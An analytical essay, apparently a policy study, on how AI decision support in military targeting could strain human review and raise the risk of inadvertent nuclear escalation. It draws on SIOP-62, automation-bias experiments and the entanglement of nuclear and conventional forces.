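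Guidance can also go out of date. On the first day of the strait campaign, cutting the coastal state's military communications helps to protect shipping, so the software gives those sites a high value. On the fourth day, the coastal state's government hints that it might accept a ceasefire. The president now wants its leaders to be able to reach their forces and order them to stop shooting. Destroying a communications site now works against that aim, and the error is in D rather than in r or λ. Sensors update the target list by the minute, but the new aim reaches the software only after somebody writes it down and somebody else enters it. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) point out in *Artificial Intelligence in War* that data can lose their relevance when a mission's objectives change, and that it takes human judgment to notice.

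Even a staff with complete files and fresh guidance would struggle to estimate r, because nuclear-armed states have never fought a nuclear war with each other, and serious crises between them have been rare and unlike one another. McDonnell and colleagues therefore expect most of the data available for training military AI to describe peacetime competition, in which an act can mean something quite different than it does in a crisis or war. They give the example of a decision-support system that has learned to treat a massive cyberattack as possible grounds for a nuclear response. In a war that has already killed thousands, an opponent who switches from missiles to a cyberattack may be trying to de-escalate. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, adds that a system trained on other kinds of crisis would be more likely to miss or misinterpret the signals in a nuclear one.

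Even if historians found 60 past strikes much like the one the commander is planning, and no opponent had mistaken any of them for a nuclear attack, the risk could still be nearly 5% per strike. At that rate, 60 strikes in a row would pass without such a mistake about one time in 20. To be 95% confident that the risk was below 1%, the historians would need about 300 such cases. The real record has far fewer. SIPRI notes that Ukraine has used drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and early-warning radar, and Russia did not reply with nuclear weapons. Those attacks are among the closest cases available, but Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russian leaders had no reason to expect a Ukrainian nuclear strike to follow.

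Developers can fill the gap with simulated crises, but a model may then overfit, learning patterns that recur in the simulations but mean little in practice. Klare and Liang describe a warning system that learns such patterns from thousands of simulated surprise attacks and later mistakes a conventional strike for the prelude to a nuclear one. SIPRI doubts that software can infer a nation's resolve from its actions as well as it can predict where a missile will land. Human experts can't reliably calculate resolve either, but an expert who admits this and refers the commander to headquarters is more useful than a program that reports a value of zero.

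### Twenty small risks

The remaining failure can occur even when every entry in the database is correct. Suppose the president forbids any single strike with more than a 2% chance of a nuclear misreading. The staff submits twenty strikes over a week, each with a risk of exactly 2%, and the software clears them all. If the risks are independent, the chance that the coastal state misreads none of the strikes is 0.98^20, or about 67%, which leaves a 33% chance that it misreads at least one. The president might well have refused a campaign with that much total risk, but nobody asked the president to approve the total.

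If the president had wanted to limit the risk for the whole campaign to 5%, each of the twenty strikes could have carried a risk of only about 0.26%, and a larger campaign would have needed a lower limit per strike. The first day of the Iran war had about 1,000 targets. At that pace, a risk of one in 10,000 per strike would add up to almost 10% in a day. This comparison concerns only the number of strikes, but it suggests that a low risk per target is a poor guide for commanders to the total risk of a fast campaign.

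The independence assumption is probably wrong because the coastal state's leaders don't judge each strike afresh. They may have decided before the war that the other side would never attack their nuclear forces, in which case they will misread none of the twenty strikes, or they may have decided the opposite. If each strike really has a 2% chance of being misread, the chance of at least one misreading must lie between 2%, if the leaders misread either all the strikes or none, and 40%, if they never misread more than one.

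The total risk could still exceed 40%, because the 2% estimate may hold only for a strike on an otherwise quiet day. Leaders might see one destroyed radar as an accident of war but begin to suspect a plan to blind the country by the fifteenth. If the risk starts at 2% and rises by half a percentage point with each strike, the total reaches about 76%. The leaders might instead get used to the bombing and worry less about each new strike. Nobody has the data to say which pattern is more likely, so the 33% figure illustrates how small risks add up and is not a forecast.

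Experience during the campaign can reinforce the mistake. If each strike carries a 2% risk of an incident, there is a two-in-three chance that all twenty pass without one. A staff that had recorded the risk as zero would then feel that events had proved it right, and software that updates its estimates from results would also count those results as evidence for the zero estimate.

### The first American nuclear war plan

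Planners were leaving out strategic considerations long before AI. In 1960 the United States produced its first comprehensive plan for nuclear war, the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962, or SIOP-62. It combined the nuclear forces of the Air Force, Navy and Army in one attack on the Soviet Union, China and their allies. According to *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), a Joint Chiefs of Staff transcript of the briefing President Kennedy received, the planners cut a list of more than 80,000 potential targets to 3,729 installations and covered these with 1,060 aim points. With at least 14 hours to prepare, American forces would have had 3,267 nuclear weapons ready to launch.

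Much of that number came from the damage requirements. *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004), a collection of declassified papers, reconstructs them from partly censored documents. A draft of the targeting guidance seems to have required a 90% probability of severely damaging Soviet and Chinese nuclear forces and, in cities, a 90% probability of destroying half the industrial floor space. The final guidance also required at least a 75% assurance that the necessary weapons would arrive. The plan averaged 85%, according to histories published in *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr, 2007). Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, complained that the figure was 97% for 202 aim points.

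Seemingly modest differences between these percentages have a large effect on the number of weapons needed. A paper in Burr's 2004 collection gives each aircraft or missile on alert a 74.5% chance of reaching its target. If those chances are independent, one is almost enough for 75% assurance, two give about 93%, and three are needed to exceed 97%. In February 1961, Herbert York, the Pentagon's research director, told Robert McNamara, the new defense secretary, that lowering the required probability of severe damage from 90% to 70% would halve the force, while raising it to 99% would double it.

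York's figures match the mathematics of assigning several weapons to one target. If each weapon succeeds with probability p, the number needed to reach a required probability P is log(1 − P) ÷ log(1 − p). Raising P from 90% to 99% doubles the number of weapons whatever p is, because it cuts the permitted chance of failure from one in ten to one in a hundred. Someone who writes "99%" into a directive may not realise that this means twice as many nuclear explosions as "90%".

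The planners' method also left out much of the destruction those explosions would cause. It counted only blast damage and ignored fire and radiation. A weapon that missed its target scored zero, although Burke pointed out that misses would "kill a lot of Russians and Chinese". When McNamara asked how many weapons the criteria would assign to a city like Hiroshima or Nagasaki, he was told three of 80 kilotons each, although the United States had destroyed Nagasaki with a single 22-kiloton bomb. The planners also gave each target a point value, much like D in the invented formula, and the Army called these values arbitrary.

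The planners accounted for fallout but understated it. According to the Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964), they calculated the dose to friendly populations as if one weapon would explode at each aim point, although many aim points had several. They also left out fallout from Soviet weapons. According to this history, the plan stayed within the prescribed radiation limits, but according to the command's earlier history, which Burr published, the strikes would have exceeded them. The counting method may explain part of the disagreement. Even with a calculation and an official limit, Admiral Harry Felt, the commander in the Pacific, still feared that American weapons could be a hazard to Americans.

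General David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, raised the objection closest to decoupling. At a briefing, he saw a chart that put Chinese deaths in the tens of millions and asked whether there was an option to leave China out if it was not fighting. General Thomas Power, who commanded the Strategic Air Command and directed the joint planning staff, reportedly replied that he hoped nobody would think of that "because it would really screw up the plan". Burr takes this exchange from Fred Kaplan's history of the period, but a February 1961 memorandum from Shoup confirms the substance. President Eisenhower had approved a policy in 1959 that allowed attacks on China "as necessary", but the planners had turned this into a single list of targets for the whole communist bloc.

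The plan was hard to change in a crisis. Its 14 execution options differed in how long the forces had to prepare, not in the purpose of the attack. According to the briefing for Kennedy, a president could spare most targets in Eastern Europe or order forces not to attack cities directly. But the Joint Chiefs warned that the plan was "designed for execution as a whole" and that there was no effective way to rework it quickly once the order had gone out. They had reason to worry that a Soviet attack might leave communications in ruins, and that a complicated set of choices could then leave American forces unable to respond at all. They also doubted that Soviet leaders could tell a limited attack from a total one.

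A week before the briefing, during the Berlin crisis, the White House aide Carl Kaysen was arguing that planning for general war needed review alongside planning for Berlin. The crisis was regional, but the existing plan called for a war against the entire communist bloc. *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), a memo to Kennedy's military adviser, summarises the argument and includes a possible alternative, a small surprise attack on the Soviet Union's long-range nuclear forces.

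The leaders were partly responsible. George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, thought the plan excessive but faithful to its directives, and Eisenhower had approved the underlying choice of targets in February 1960 despite earlier misgivings about overkill. After hearing Kistiakowsky's report, Eisenhower told an aide that the plan frightened the devil out of him. The planners had lost the political distinction between enemies and countries not at war when they turned policy into a target list. They had also followed numerical guidance to a result that appalled Eisenhower, despite his earlier approval.

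Objections from the Army, the Navy, the Marines and the White House led to little immediate change. Power considered the old guidance good enough for the next plan. When the Navy ran its own war game of SIOP-62 with civilian contractors, Power complained of a possible security breach, stopped the planning staff's manual games and had the information destroyed. McNamara obtained a more flexible plan in 1962, with five attack options, but it still required a 90% expectancy of severe damage to nuclear sites. A review in June 1964 set the figure at 95% for the most important nuclear targets, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction* (2018). Presidents did not get limited nuclear options until the late 1970s and early 1980s.

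SIOP-62 is an imperfect precedent for theatre planning, because officers wrote it in peacetime for all-out war and never carried it out. It does show that a staff can meet every numerical requirement and still lose sight of the plan's purpose. Computers did not cause this failure, although the Strategic Air Command had argued that its computing power was a reason to give it control of the work. A Navy inquiry found that computers did less than 5% of the command's targeting. The Navy was a rival and had an interest in a low figure, but it gave a detailed account of how much the staff did by hand.

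### Prediction and judgment

Goldfarb, an economist, and Lindsay, a political scientist, divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action to sort out which parts of such a plan a machine could take over. Prediction means filling in missing information from available information, such as whether a blurred shape is a missile launcher or where it will be in an hour. Judgment means specifying payoffs, that is, deciding how much each possible outcome matters. The idea comes from economics, where *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) sets out a formal theory of it.

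In the invented formula, r is a prediction and λ is a judgment. D combines both, because the chance of destroying a radar is a prediction but the value of destroying it depends on what the war is for. SIOP-62 got both prediction and judgment wrong. Its planners counted only blast, which poorly predicted what the weapons would do, and they planned to attack China whether or not it was at war, a judgment they had no authority to make. Goldfarb and Lindsay consider defining success and the limits that apply to be the most important judgment in military command.

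They expect machines to do best where data are plentiful and the payoffs are clear:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear payoffs** | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics | Automation is risky, as when it picks the wrong target |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

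Campaign planning belongs at the lower left, but it includes a question that belongs at the lower right, which is how the coastal state's leaders will interpret the campaign. A staff can leave this question out by asking the software only which plan saves the most ships. Because data on ships, missiles and aircraft are plentiful and everyone agrees that saving ships is good, the whole problem then seems to belong at the upper left, with fuel deliveries and spare parts. The software may answer this easier question very well while the harder one remains unanswered.

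In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) expect AI to raise the demand for human judgment, because judgment complements the prediction that AI makes easier. They don't share the common fear that AI will speed up combat and make inadvertent escalation more likely. If leaders can specify their judgment in advance, one decision at the top can govern thousands of automated actions. If they can't, people have to judge each case, and the work spreads to junior officers, who will need to understand politics as well as software. Opponents will respond by attacking that judgment with disinformation and moral controversy. Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that wars fought with AI will be uncertain and full of organisational friction.

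This is a good argument that armed forces will need more judgment, but they may not have it when they need it. Software can multiply the number of proposed targets within weeks, while training an officer who understands the coastal state's nuclear forces takes years, and a headquarters may have only two or three of them. If the number of these officers stays the same as predictions multiply, they can give each prediction less attention.

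Their account of what machines can do is also out of date. In 2020 they wrote about pattern recognition and statistical forecasts, and thought AI could help little with political preferences and moral values. Current language models can write a competent argument about whether a radar is worth the risk of destroying it, and may even suggest a sensible λ. Brenner expects AI to improve short-term political forecasting, which would help with r, but still holds that leaders can't rely on it for judgment. The distinction between forecasting and judgment now matters mainly because only the president has the authority to decide how many ships are worth losing to avoid a small chance of nuclear war. A model can propose a number, but if an officer accepts the number its output implies without noticing it, the president hasn't made that decision.

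### What AI changes

Human staffs also make all of these errors, as SIOP-62 shows, so the case against AI depends on whether AI makes the errors more frequent or harder to find.

The clearest difference is volume. Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* reports that machine-learning systems helped Israeli analysts go from producing about 50 targets a year to as many as 100 a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign against Iran, said that AI tools had cut processes from hours or days to seconds. Suppose that one target in 500 has an unrecorded link to nuclear forces. A staff producing 50 targets a year would come across such a target about once a decade, while a staff producing 100 a day would do so about every five days, even if the software's error rate is no higher than that of the people it replaced.

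Shared software can also spread one error across many headquarters. SIOP-62 had critics partly because the Army, Navy and Air Force had different methods and interests, and each had officers who could check the others' calculations. If every regional command uses the same program, and it leaves out the same strategic limit, their plans may agree because they share the error. A commander who asks a second headquarters to check the first would then get the same mistake twice and might be reassured by the agreement.

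The reasons behind a recommendation may be harder to examine too. Burke could attack the planners' rule that only blast counted because they had stated it. Lin notes that a machine-learning system stores what it has learned in a vast set of numbers, from which people generally can't reconstruct the reasons for its recommendations. Lin therefore considers AI better suited to optimisation, where people can measure the result, than to recommending courses of action. The next satellite image will reveal that the software gave the wrong coordinates for a radar, but an error in its estimate of the risk of nuclear escalation may not show until the opponent reacts.

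AI may also change when people exercise judgment. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, an article published by War on the Rocks in 2026, argues that most earlier military technologies supplied information for a decision or carried one out, leaving a person to reach the conclusion in between, whereas AI targeting systems reach a conclusion that people then review. This overstates the change, since the officers who briefed Kennedy also brought a finished plan. But a large staff needs months and many arguments to finish a plan by hand, and each argument gives someone a chance to ask a question like Shoup's about China.

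AI could also remove some of the old errors. A current program could calculate the fallout from all 3,267 weapons, whereas the planners of 1960 assumed one per aim point. It could check every target for links to nuclear forces, flag the empty fields and keep the running total of risk across a campaign that a tired staff might forget. An officer who asked a capable language model to find fault with the plan might well get Shoup's question in reply, but a program that scores plans only by the damage they do would leave China on the target list.

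## How machine speed weakens review by higher command

An objection like Shoup's is useful only if somebody has time to raise it and somebody senior has time to answer it. When software produces a target list in minutes, the armed forces have to set that time aside.

The standard account of speed in war comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who flew fighters in Korea. He described a decision as a loop with four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. A pilot sees an enemy aircraft, works out what it is doing, chooses a manoeuvre and flies it, then looks again. If one pilot completes the loop faster, the other is always responding to a situation that has already changed. Boyd came to care most about orientation, the step in which training, experience and culture shape how a person interprets what they observe. In *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*,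 Raska (2025) describes how Boyd extended the loop from dogfights to whole campaigns, and says his ideas arguably influenced the US Army's 1982 manual, which introduced the operational level of war.

### Fast loops inside slow ones

In Boyd's briefing slides, collected in Air University's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, each level of command from platoon to theatre has its own decision loop, which takes longer the more events the commander has to consider. The faster rhythm of the lower levels should therefore work within the slower rhythm and larger pattern of the higher ones, or the whole force loses cohesion.

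Suppose the president reconsiders the aims of the strait campaign every two days, when the diplomats report. A strike cell with a ten-minute loop completes 288 loops on the same guidance between reviews. If AI cuts the loop to one minute and the president's schedule stays the same, the cell completes 2,880. A mistake in the guidance can then affect ten times as many strikes before the president reviews it again.

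Boyd wanted to coordinate the levels of command through trust more than supervision. A superior sets the goal, and the subordinate decides how to achieve it and may challenge the mission if it no longer fits the situation. Boyd thought this worked only among officers with a common outlook, and quoted a German general who attributed that outlook to long years of identical training. A program that only ranks strikes has no way to challenge its mission. A language model could, but only if its makers gave it the president's aims and an officer to report to.

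Boyd argued from historical examples, mainly German offensives in the Second World War, and his own slides list Russia and the Ardennes among the failures. Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, doubts that a model of one pilot fighting another can describe a whole chain of command. Daniels also warns that a force can complete its own loop so fast that it loses touch with its opponent's. If the coastal state's leaders need a day to agree on a ceasefire, a force that acts every minute will have struck many more targets before it learns of their decision.

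### Why tactical AI has effects higher up

Johnson (2022) argues in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* that confining AI to tactical decisions will do little to confine its effects. Government pledges on human control suggest that AI is safer in lower-level decisions, because they mostly protect the final nuclear decision. Johnson overstates the case by claiming that tactical decisions "invariably have strategic effects", since destroying a truck usually has none. But the argument requires only that a few strikes have such effects and that nobody can reliably identify them in advance. Both conditions are plausible when the opponent hides which of its radars serve its nuclear forces.

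Johnson also argues that soldiers with too much data and too little time will hand more of their judgment to the machine. This will blur the line between machine prediction and human judgment, even if the rules still clearly separate the two. Johnson cites research in which time pressure made people defer to machines more often. However, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI advice in pathology, notes that some experiments found greater reliance under time pressure and others found less.

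Speed also strains communication between junior officers and their superiors. Johnson fears that junior officers will follow recommendations they have no time to question, while senior commanders with live video become "tactical generals" who run individual strikes remotely. A president who spends ten minutes watching one strike in the strait may feel in control of the war while several other strikes go ahead unseen.

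Johnson derives all this from theory and offers no case in which AI had these effects. Part of the article also relies on the claim that machines can't cope with new situations, which has become harder to defend since 2022. The conclusion doesn't depend on that claim, because even a faultless tactical program increases the number of decisions that higher command should check.

### Sixty strikes an hour

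Suppose the strait commander's software proposes 60 strikes an hour, and three officers review them for the risk of escalation. A proper check takes ten minutes. The officer reads the target file and the president's latest guidance, then calls a specialist to ask whether the site also serves the coastal state's nuclear forces. Checking all 60 strikes would take 600 minutes of work, but the three officers have only 180 minutes between them each hour.

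| Choice | Result each hour | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Check 18 fully, let the rest go ahead | 42 strikes with no check | Any danger among the 42 |
| Check 18 fully, hold the rest | 42 proposals join a queue | Targets that move before their turn comes |
| Check all 60 for three minutes each | 60 approvals | The telephone call and most of the thinking |
| Limit the software to 18 proposals | 18 full checks | 70% of the tempo |
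| Add seven trained officers | 60 full checks | Specialists whom other headquarters need |

Holding the unchecked proposals would leave a queue of 336 after an eight-hour shift, or almost 19 hours of work. Few commanders would accept that, even if it seems safest, and trained officers to review the backlog are scarce. A commander who refuses to slow down will probably have to choose between 18 full checks an hour and 60 short ones.

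If a full check finds 90% of hidden links to nuclear forces, and the officers pick their 18 proposals at random, they can expect to find 27% of the links among all 60 (0.3 × 0.9). Short checks of all 60 do better if each has more than a 27% chance of finding a link that exists. That is quite possible when the answer is in the file, but a three-minute check may find almost nothing when the answer requires a telephone call.

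A hurried officer is also likely to drop the hardest question first. In British targeting doctrine, according to War on the Rocks, a legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. The legal adviser can apply established rules, but no fixed rule tells the policy adviser whether a lawful strike would wreck a ceasefire. Short checks also leave a misleading record, because higher command sees 60 approvals with an officer's name on each. If the officer had fully checked only 18 targets, someone could at least ask about the 42 left blank.

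Letting the software choose the 18 proposals that most need a full check works well for dangers already on record. But a site whose nuclear role nobody has recorded would look harmless and fall to the bottom of the list, so the software's selection could be worse than a random one at catching hidden links.

Published figures suggest that real headquarters could face a similar shortage. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report in *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven with only 20 people, performed about as well as a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. That leaves nearly 2,000 fewer people who might notice something wrong. Language models then raised the number of targets Maven could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets*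 (2026). If officers spent ten minutes checking each of 5,000 targets, they would need 833 hours a day, though processing a target does not necessarily mean proposing to strike it.

The pace of the Iran war's first day would leave about 86 seconds for each decision, according to a calculation in War on the Rocks. That figure assumes one team makes every decision in turn, and ten teams working in parallel would have more than 14 minutes for each. Staffs can also vet fixed targets weeks before a war, so the time pressure is worst for targets that appear after the fighting starts, like the missile battery that moved in after the strait staff had drawn up its no-strike list.

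### Do officers defer to the machine?

A Carnegie Endowment essay (2026) separates the effect of decision-support systems on the scale and speed of attacks from their effect on how people respond to recommendations. Volume alone can overwhelm reviewers who have no bias. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, can also affect an officer who has plenty of time. The officer may act on a wrong recommendation, or do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. GZERO Media describes an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the machine had flagged the targets.

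Recent experiments with soldiers have found less automation bias than this anecdote suggests. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their results with those of 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then offered advice, which was sometimes wrong, and participants could change their answer.

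In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was correct. For trials with wrong advice, the researchers' statistical model put the rates at 8.3% and 18.2%. Both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of trials. The researchers count this as algorithm aversion, the rejection of sound advice because it comes from a machine, but they accept that some participants may simply have been confident in their first answer.

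*Black Box Warfare*, a study in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, used more realistic equipment, a replica of a real AI targeting system, in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Its abstract, as reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike threatened heavy collateral damage. When the system explained its recommendations, participants were less averse to them and weighed them more thoughtfully.

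Other experiments are less reassuring. In two simulations of decisions to kill, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* found that random advice from a robot made participants about 20% less accurate. The choice of participants and task may explain part of the difference. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, and evidence of the bias was much weaker when experts did tasks that matched their real work. Senior officers also seem to trust AI only conditionally. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) found that students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, surveyed in October 2023, trusted AI more when humans kept some control and its purpose was not lethal.

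The common picture of soldiers who approve whatever appears on the screen is therefore probably wrong in general. But there are three reasons why it may be closer to the truth for a hidden nuclear link:

- The cadets could check the AI's advice against a guide to aircraft shapes. Kahn and colleagues left the harder rounds, in which a hidden feature made checking impossible, out of their analysis of bias. An officer whose file doesn't mention a radar's nuclear role is in much the same position as the participants in those rounds.
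- The Israeli personnel were most sceptical when the potential harm was plain to see. A radar on an empty headland may threaten no civilians and so arouse little suspicion.
- People make more of these errors with a system that is consistently accurate, according to a review that Kahn and colleagues cite. Software that has been right about 499 ordinary targets gives an officer good reason to trust it on the 500th, which may be the one with the nuclear link.

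Operators in combat have made fatal errors both by accepting a machine's wrong identification and by rejecting a correct one. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the automated system of a US Patriot air-defence battery identified an American F-18 as hostile. The operators failed to correct it, and the battery shot down the aircraft and killed the pilot, as Johnson notes. Another Patriot battery had shot down a British Tornado earlier in the war, killing both crew members. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting a correct identification by their ship's combat system, according to Kahn and colleagues. Telling operators to trust machines less might have saved the F-18 but would not have prevented the Vincennes crew's error.

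### Plans the commander never sees

Software can also limit a commander's options before the commander has anything to approve. Johnson cites the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who argues that a system has power over people's "cognitive intake" if it selects what they see without disclosing what it left out. War on the Rocks calls a version of this the "triage trap".

In the strait, the software might generate 40 courses of action and show the commander the three that score highest. All three destroy the coastal radar network, because the best plan that spares it ranked twelfth. The commander reads the three plans carefully, distrusts the top-ranked one and picks another. A person has made the decision without automation bias, but the radars will still be destroyed. To find a plan that spares them, an officer would first have to suspect that one exists, then ask for it or for the other 37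 plans.

Commanders can also make important judgments before review begins by choosing a numerical threshold. Early reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that generated targets in Gaza, said that officers had only seconds to review its proposals. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept. If so, the commanders made an important judgment when they accepted that level, before any reviewer saw a target. A leader who wants to govern thousands of strikes has to know about such settings, because changing one can matter more than any single approval.

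### When two automated forces react to each other

Suppose the coastal state also has automated systems. Its air-defence software switches on more radars whenever it detects more aircraft, and the strait commander's software sends up more aircraft whenever more radars come on. Each rule is reasonable by itself. But if the air-defence software mistakes a flock of birds for a drone, it switches on radars, aircraft take off in response, and more radars come on. Both headquarters then see real military activity that was started by a false detection.

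If one side responds to each unit of the other's activity with a units of its own, and the other side responds with b units, each full exchange multiplies the activity by a × b. If a and b are both 0.8, each exchange is 0.64 times as large as the last, so the activity dies away. If both are 1.2, the activity grows by 44% with each exchange and is about 38 times its original size after ten, unless one side runs out of aircraft or someone stops it.

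Speed affects who can intervene, although it doesn't appear in this calculation. If human staffs need six hours for each exchange, ten exchanges take two and a half days, which gives the leaders time to telephone each other. If each exchange takes one minute, they have only ten minutes. Testing the software before the war might not reveal the danger, because each side knows only its own rule.

Errors can grow inside one side's systems as well. Shanahan warns that even a minor error can have disproportionate consequences once armed forces embed many AI models in linked systems. One program might mistake a picture of birds for drones, and the error might then enter a merged intelligence report and a threat estimate. A commander would see three systems in agreement, although all three relied on the same picture.

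The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 is the best-known example of automated systems reacting to one another in this way. The Dow Jones index of US shares fell by about 1,000 points, much of it within minutes, and soon recovered most of the loss. US regulators traced the episode to a large automated sale of share-index futures in an already nervous market. The selling program set its pace by recent trading volume and ignored the price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the selling program sell faster. A five-second halt in trading helped stop the fall. Some researchers dispute how much that sale mattered.

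The crash shows how a sensible rule can fail when it treats activity generated by other machines as independent information. Strike software could make the same mistake if it counted an opponent's alert as new evidence of hostile intent when its own side's flights had caused the alert. A military spiral would probably be slower, taking hours, because aircraft take longer to move than share orders and people still approve many of the steps. But it would also be harder to stop, because an exchange can halt trading and cancel trades, but no one can halt both armed forces at once or undo the destruction of a radar.

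There is little direct military evidence. Daniels reports that a 2020 wargame by RAND, a US research organisation, found that widespread AI and autonomous systems could lead to inadvertent escalation. Machine-speed decisions sped up escalation, and the machines responded less well than people might have to attempts to calm the crisis. A single game with imagined systems can't show how likely this is, and current models may recognise such attempts better.

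### Who gets the time that AI saves

Faster analysis could also slow a crisis down by giving leaders more time to think, consult allies or call the opponent. Shanahan lists better early warning and awareness of the situation among AI's possible stabilising effects, but expects the risks of much faster nuclear decisions to outweigh the benefits.

When an outside event sets the deadline, faster analysis leaves leaders more time to decide. Suppose the coastal state is loading missiles onto a ship that will sail in six hours. If analysts need four hours to determine whether the missiles are nuclear, the president has two hours to decide. If AI reduces the analysis to half an hour, the president has five and a half hours. The benefit could be greatest for a state that plans to launch its missiles before an incoming attack lands, since its leaders may have only minutes.

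When the commander sets the timetable and the next strike begins as soon as the analysis is ready, faster analysis only brings the strike forward. The president gains time if standing orders reserve the decision for the president, the staff reports early that a decision is needed, and the commander waits for the answer. Without those conditions, the staff is likely to use the saved time to speed up the strikes. The opposing coastal state's leaders may then also have less time to interpret each strike.

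The available evidence mostly suggests that AI increases the tempo of operations. Kahn and colleagues call AI decision support a key part of how the United States attacked thousands of Iranian targets in a short period. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, June 2026) describes another tool meant to speed up targeting. Neither account establishes that a political leader had longer to think, though the news is less likely to report extra time for deliberation than large numbers of strikes.

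AI could also speed up the review. War on the Rocks suggests that it could find relevant precedents, flag allies' concerns and continuously challenge targeting recommendations on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. If such help cut the escalation check in the strait from ten minutes to three without making it less thorough, the three officers could properly check all 60 proposals in an hour. But if the headquarters responded by raising the number of proposals to 200, they could check only 30% of them, the same share as before.

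## How an opponent can take a tactical strike for a strategic attack

Suppose one strike in the strait campaign passes every check and destroys something the coastal state's nuclear forces depend on. For the commander's staff, it is one of 60 strikes that hour. It becomes a strategic event when the coastal state's leaders find that they can no longer monitor or communicate with part of their nuclear force and don't know whether the other side intended that loss.

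### Posen and Acton

Barry Posen, a political scientist at MIT, argued that ordinary military operations in a conventional war could create this problem, and with it pressure to use nuclear weapons, without an accident or a leader who wanted nuclear war. In *Inadvertent Nuclear War?*, Posen (1982) examined NATO's northern flank, where the Soviet Union kept many of its missile submarines. A NATO fleet hunting Soviet attack submarines to protect its convoys would also have threatened the missile submarines in the same waters. Posen (1992) extended the argument to land and air war in *Inadvertent Escalation*.

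James Acton, co-director of the Carnegie Endowment's nuclear policy programme, studies entanglement, the sharing of bases, launchers, sensors or communications by nuclear and conventional forces. In *For Better or for Worse* (2019), he calls a conventional strike on a shared command or warning system an "incidental attack" if the attacker's only aim is to win the conventional war. He expects such attacks to become more likely and more harmful because conventional weapons can reach more of these systems, and American, Russian and Chinese war plans include attacks on them. The United States also relies more on shared equipment and has cut back on spares since the Cold War to save money.

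*Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) describes several ways incidental attacks could cause escalation. The most familiar is crisis instability, in which a state fears that it will lose its nuclear forces unless it acts quickly. Russia might then move its mobile missiles out of their garrisons, put bombers on alert or threaten nuclear use, and the United States could interpret any of these steps as preparation for a nuclear attack. In extreme circumstances, Russia might fire a few nuclear weapons to frighten the United States into stopping.

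A state could also escalate without fearing for its own missiles. If China attacked American early-warning satellites to help its regional missiles get past US defences, Washington might conclude that a nuclear attack on the American homeland was coming. Acton and colleagues call this "misinterpreted warning". Even if Washington expected no such attack, it might worry about losing the sensors it would need to find and destroy Chinese mobile missiles later, and feel pressed to act before that "damage-limitation window" closed.

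### Weapons and sensors with two jobs

Russia's Iskander system fires short-range missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. China's longer-range DF-26 reportedly has a single version that accepts either. An image-recognition program can learn to find a DF-26 launcher, but if the missile looks the same with either warhead, more training images won't help the program tell which one it carries. In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, Acton imagines American forces hunting what they believe are conventional DF-26s and destroying nuclear ones, which China would find "extremely escalatory".

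The same ambiguity affects missiles in flight, but experience with them is more reassuring. Russia has fired large numbers of dual-capable Iskander, Kalibr and Kinzhal missiles at Ukraine, and no nuclear power has responded as though a nuclear attack were under way. In *Pathways to Disaster*, Van Hooft, Ellison and Sweijs (2023) worried more that Russia, having used up much of its stock, might fear losing the rest. Even so, they rated entanglement as the smallest of four sources of added risk from the war, and were most concerned about the strain on Russia's military organisation.

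Bombers have had both conventional and nuclear roles since 1945. An air force that wants to stop conventional cruise-missile raids has good reason to destroy the bombers on their runways, but doing so also reduces the number of aircraft available for nuclear missions. If Russia put nuclear-armed bombers in the air to protect them, American forces might mistake them for aircraft on a conventional raid and shoot them down.

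Early-warning satellites detect the heat of missile launches. The United States uses its own to warn of nuclear attack and to cue defences against conventional missiles. Russian satellites may have played little part in conventional war so far, but Acton expects that to change if the United States deploys conventional hypersonic gliders. These fly too low for early-warning radars to detect them well, so satellites would probably be the best way to detect their launch. In a conventional war, the American military would then have a reason to attack satellites that Russia also needs for nuclear warning. Buying a conventional weapon could thus create a dangerous target years before any commander or program selects it.

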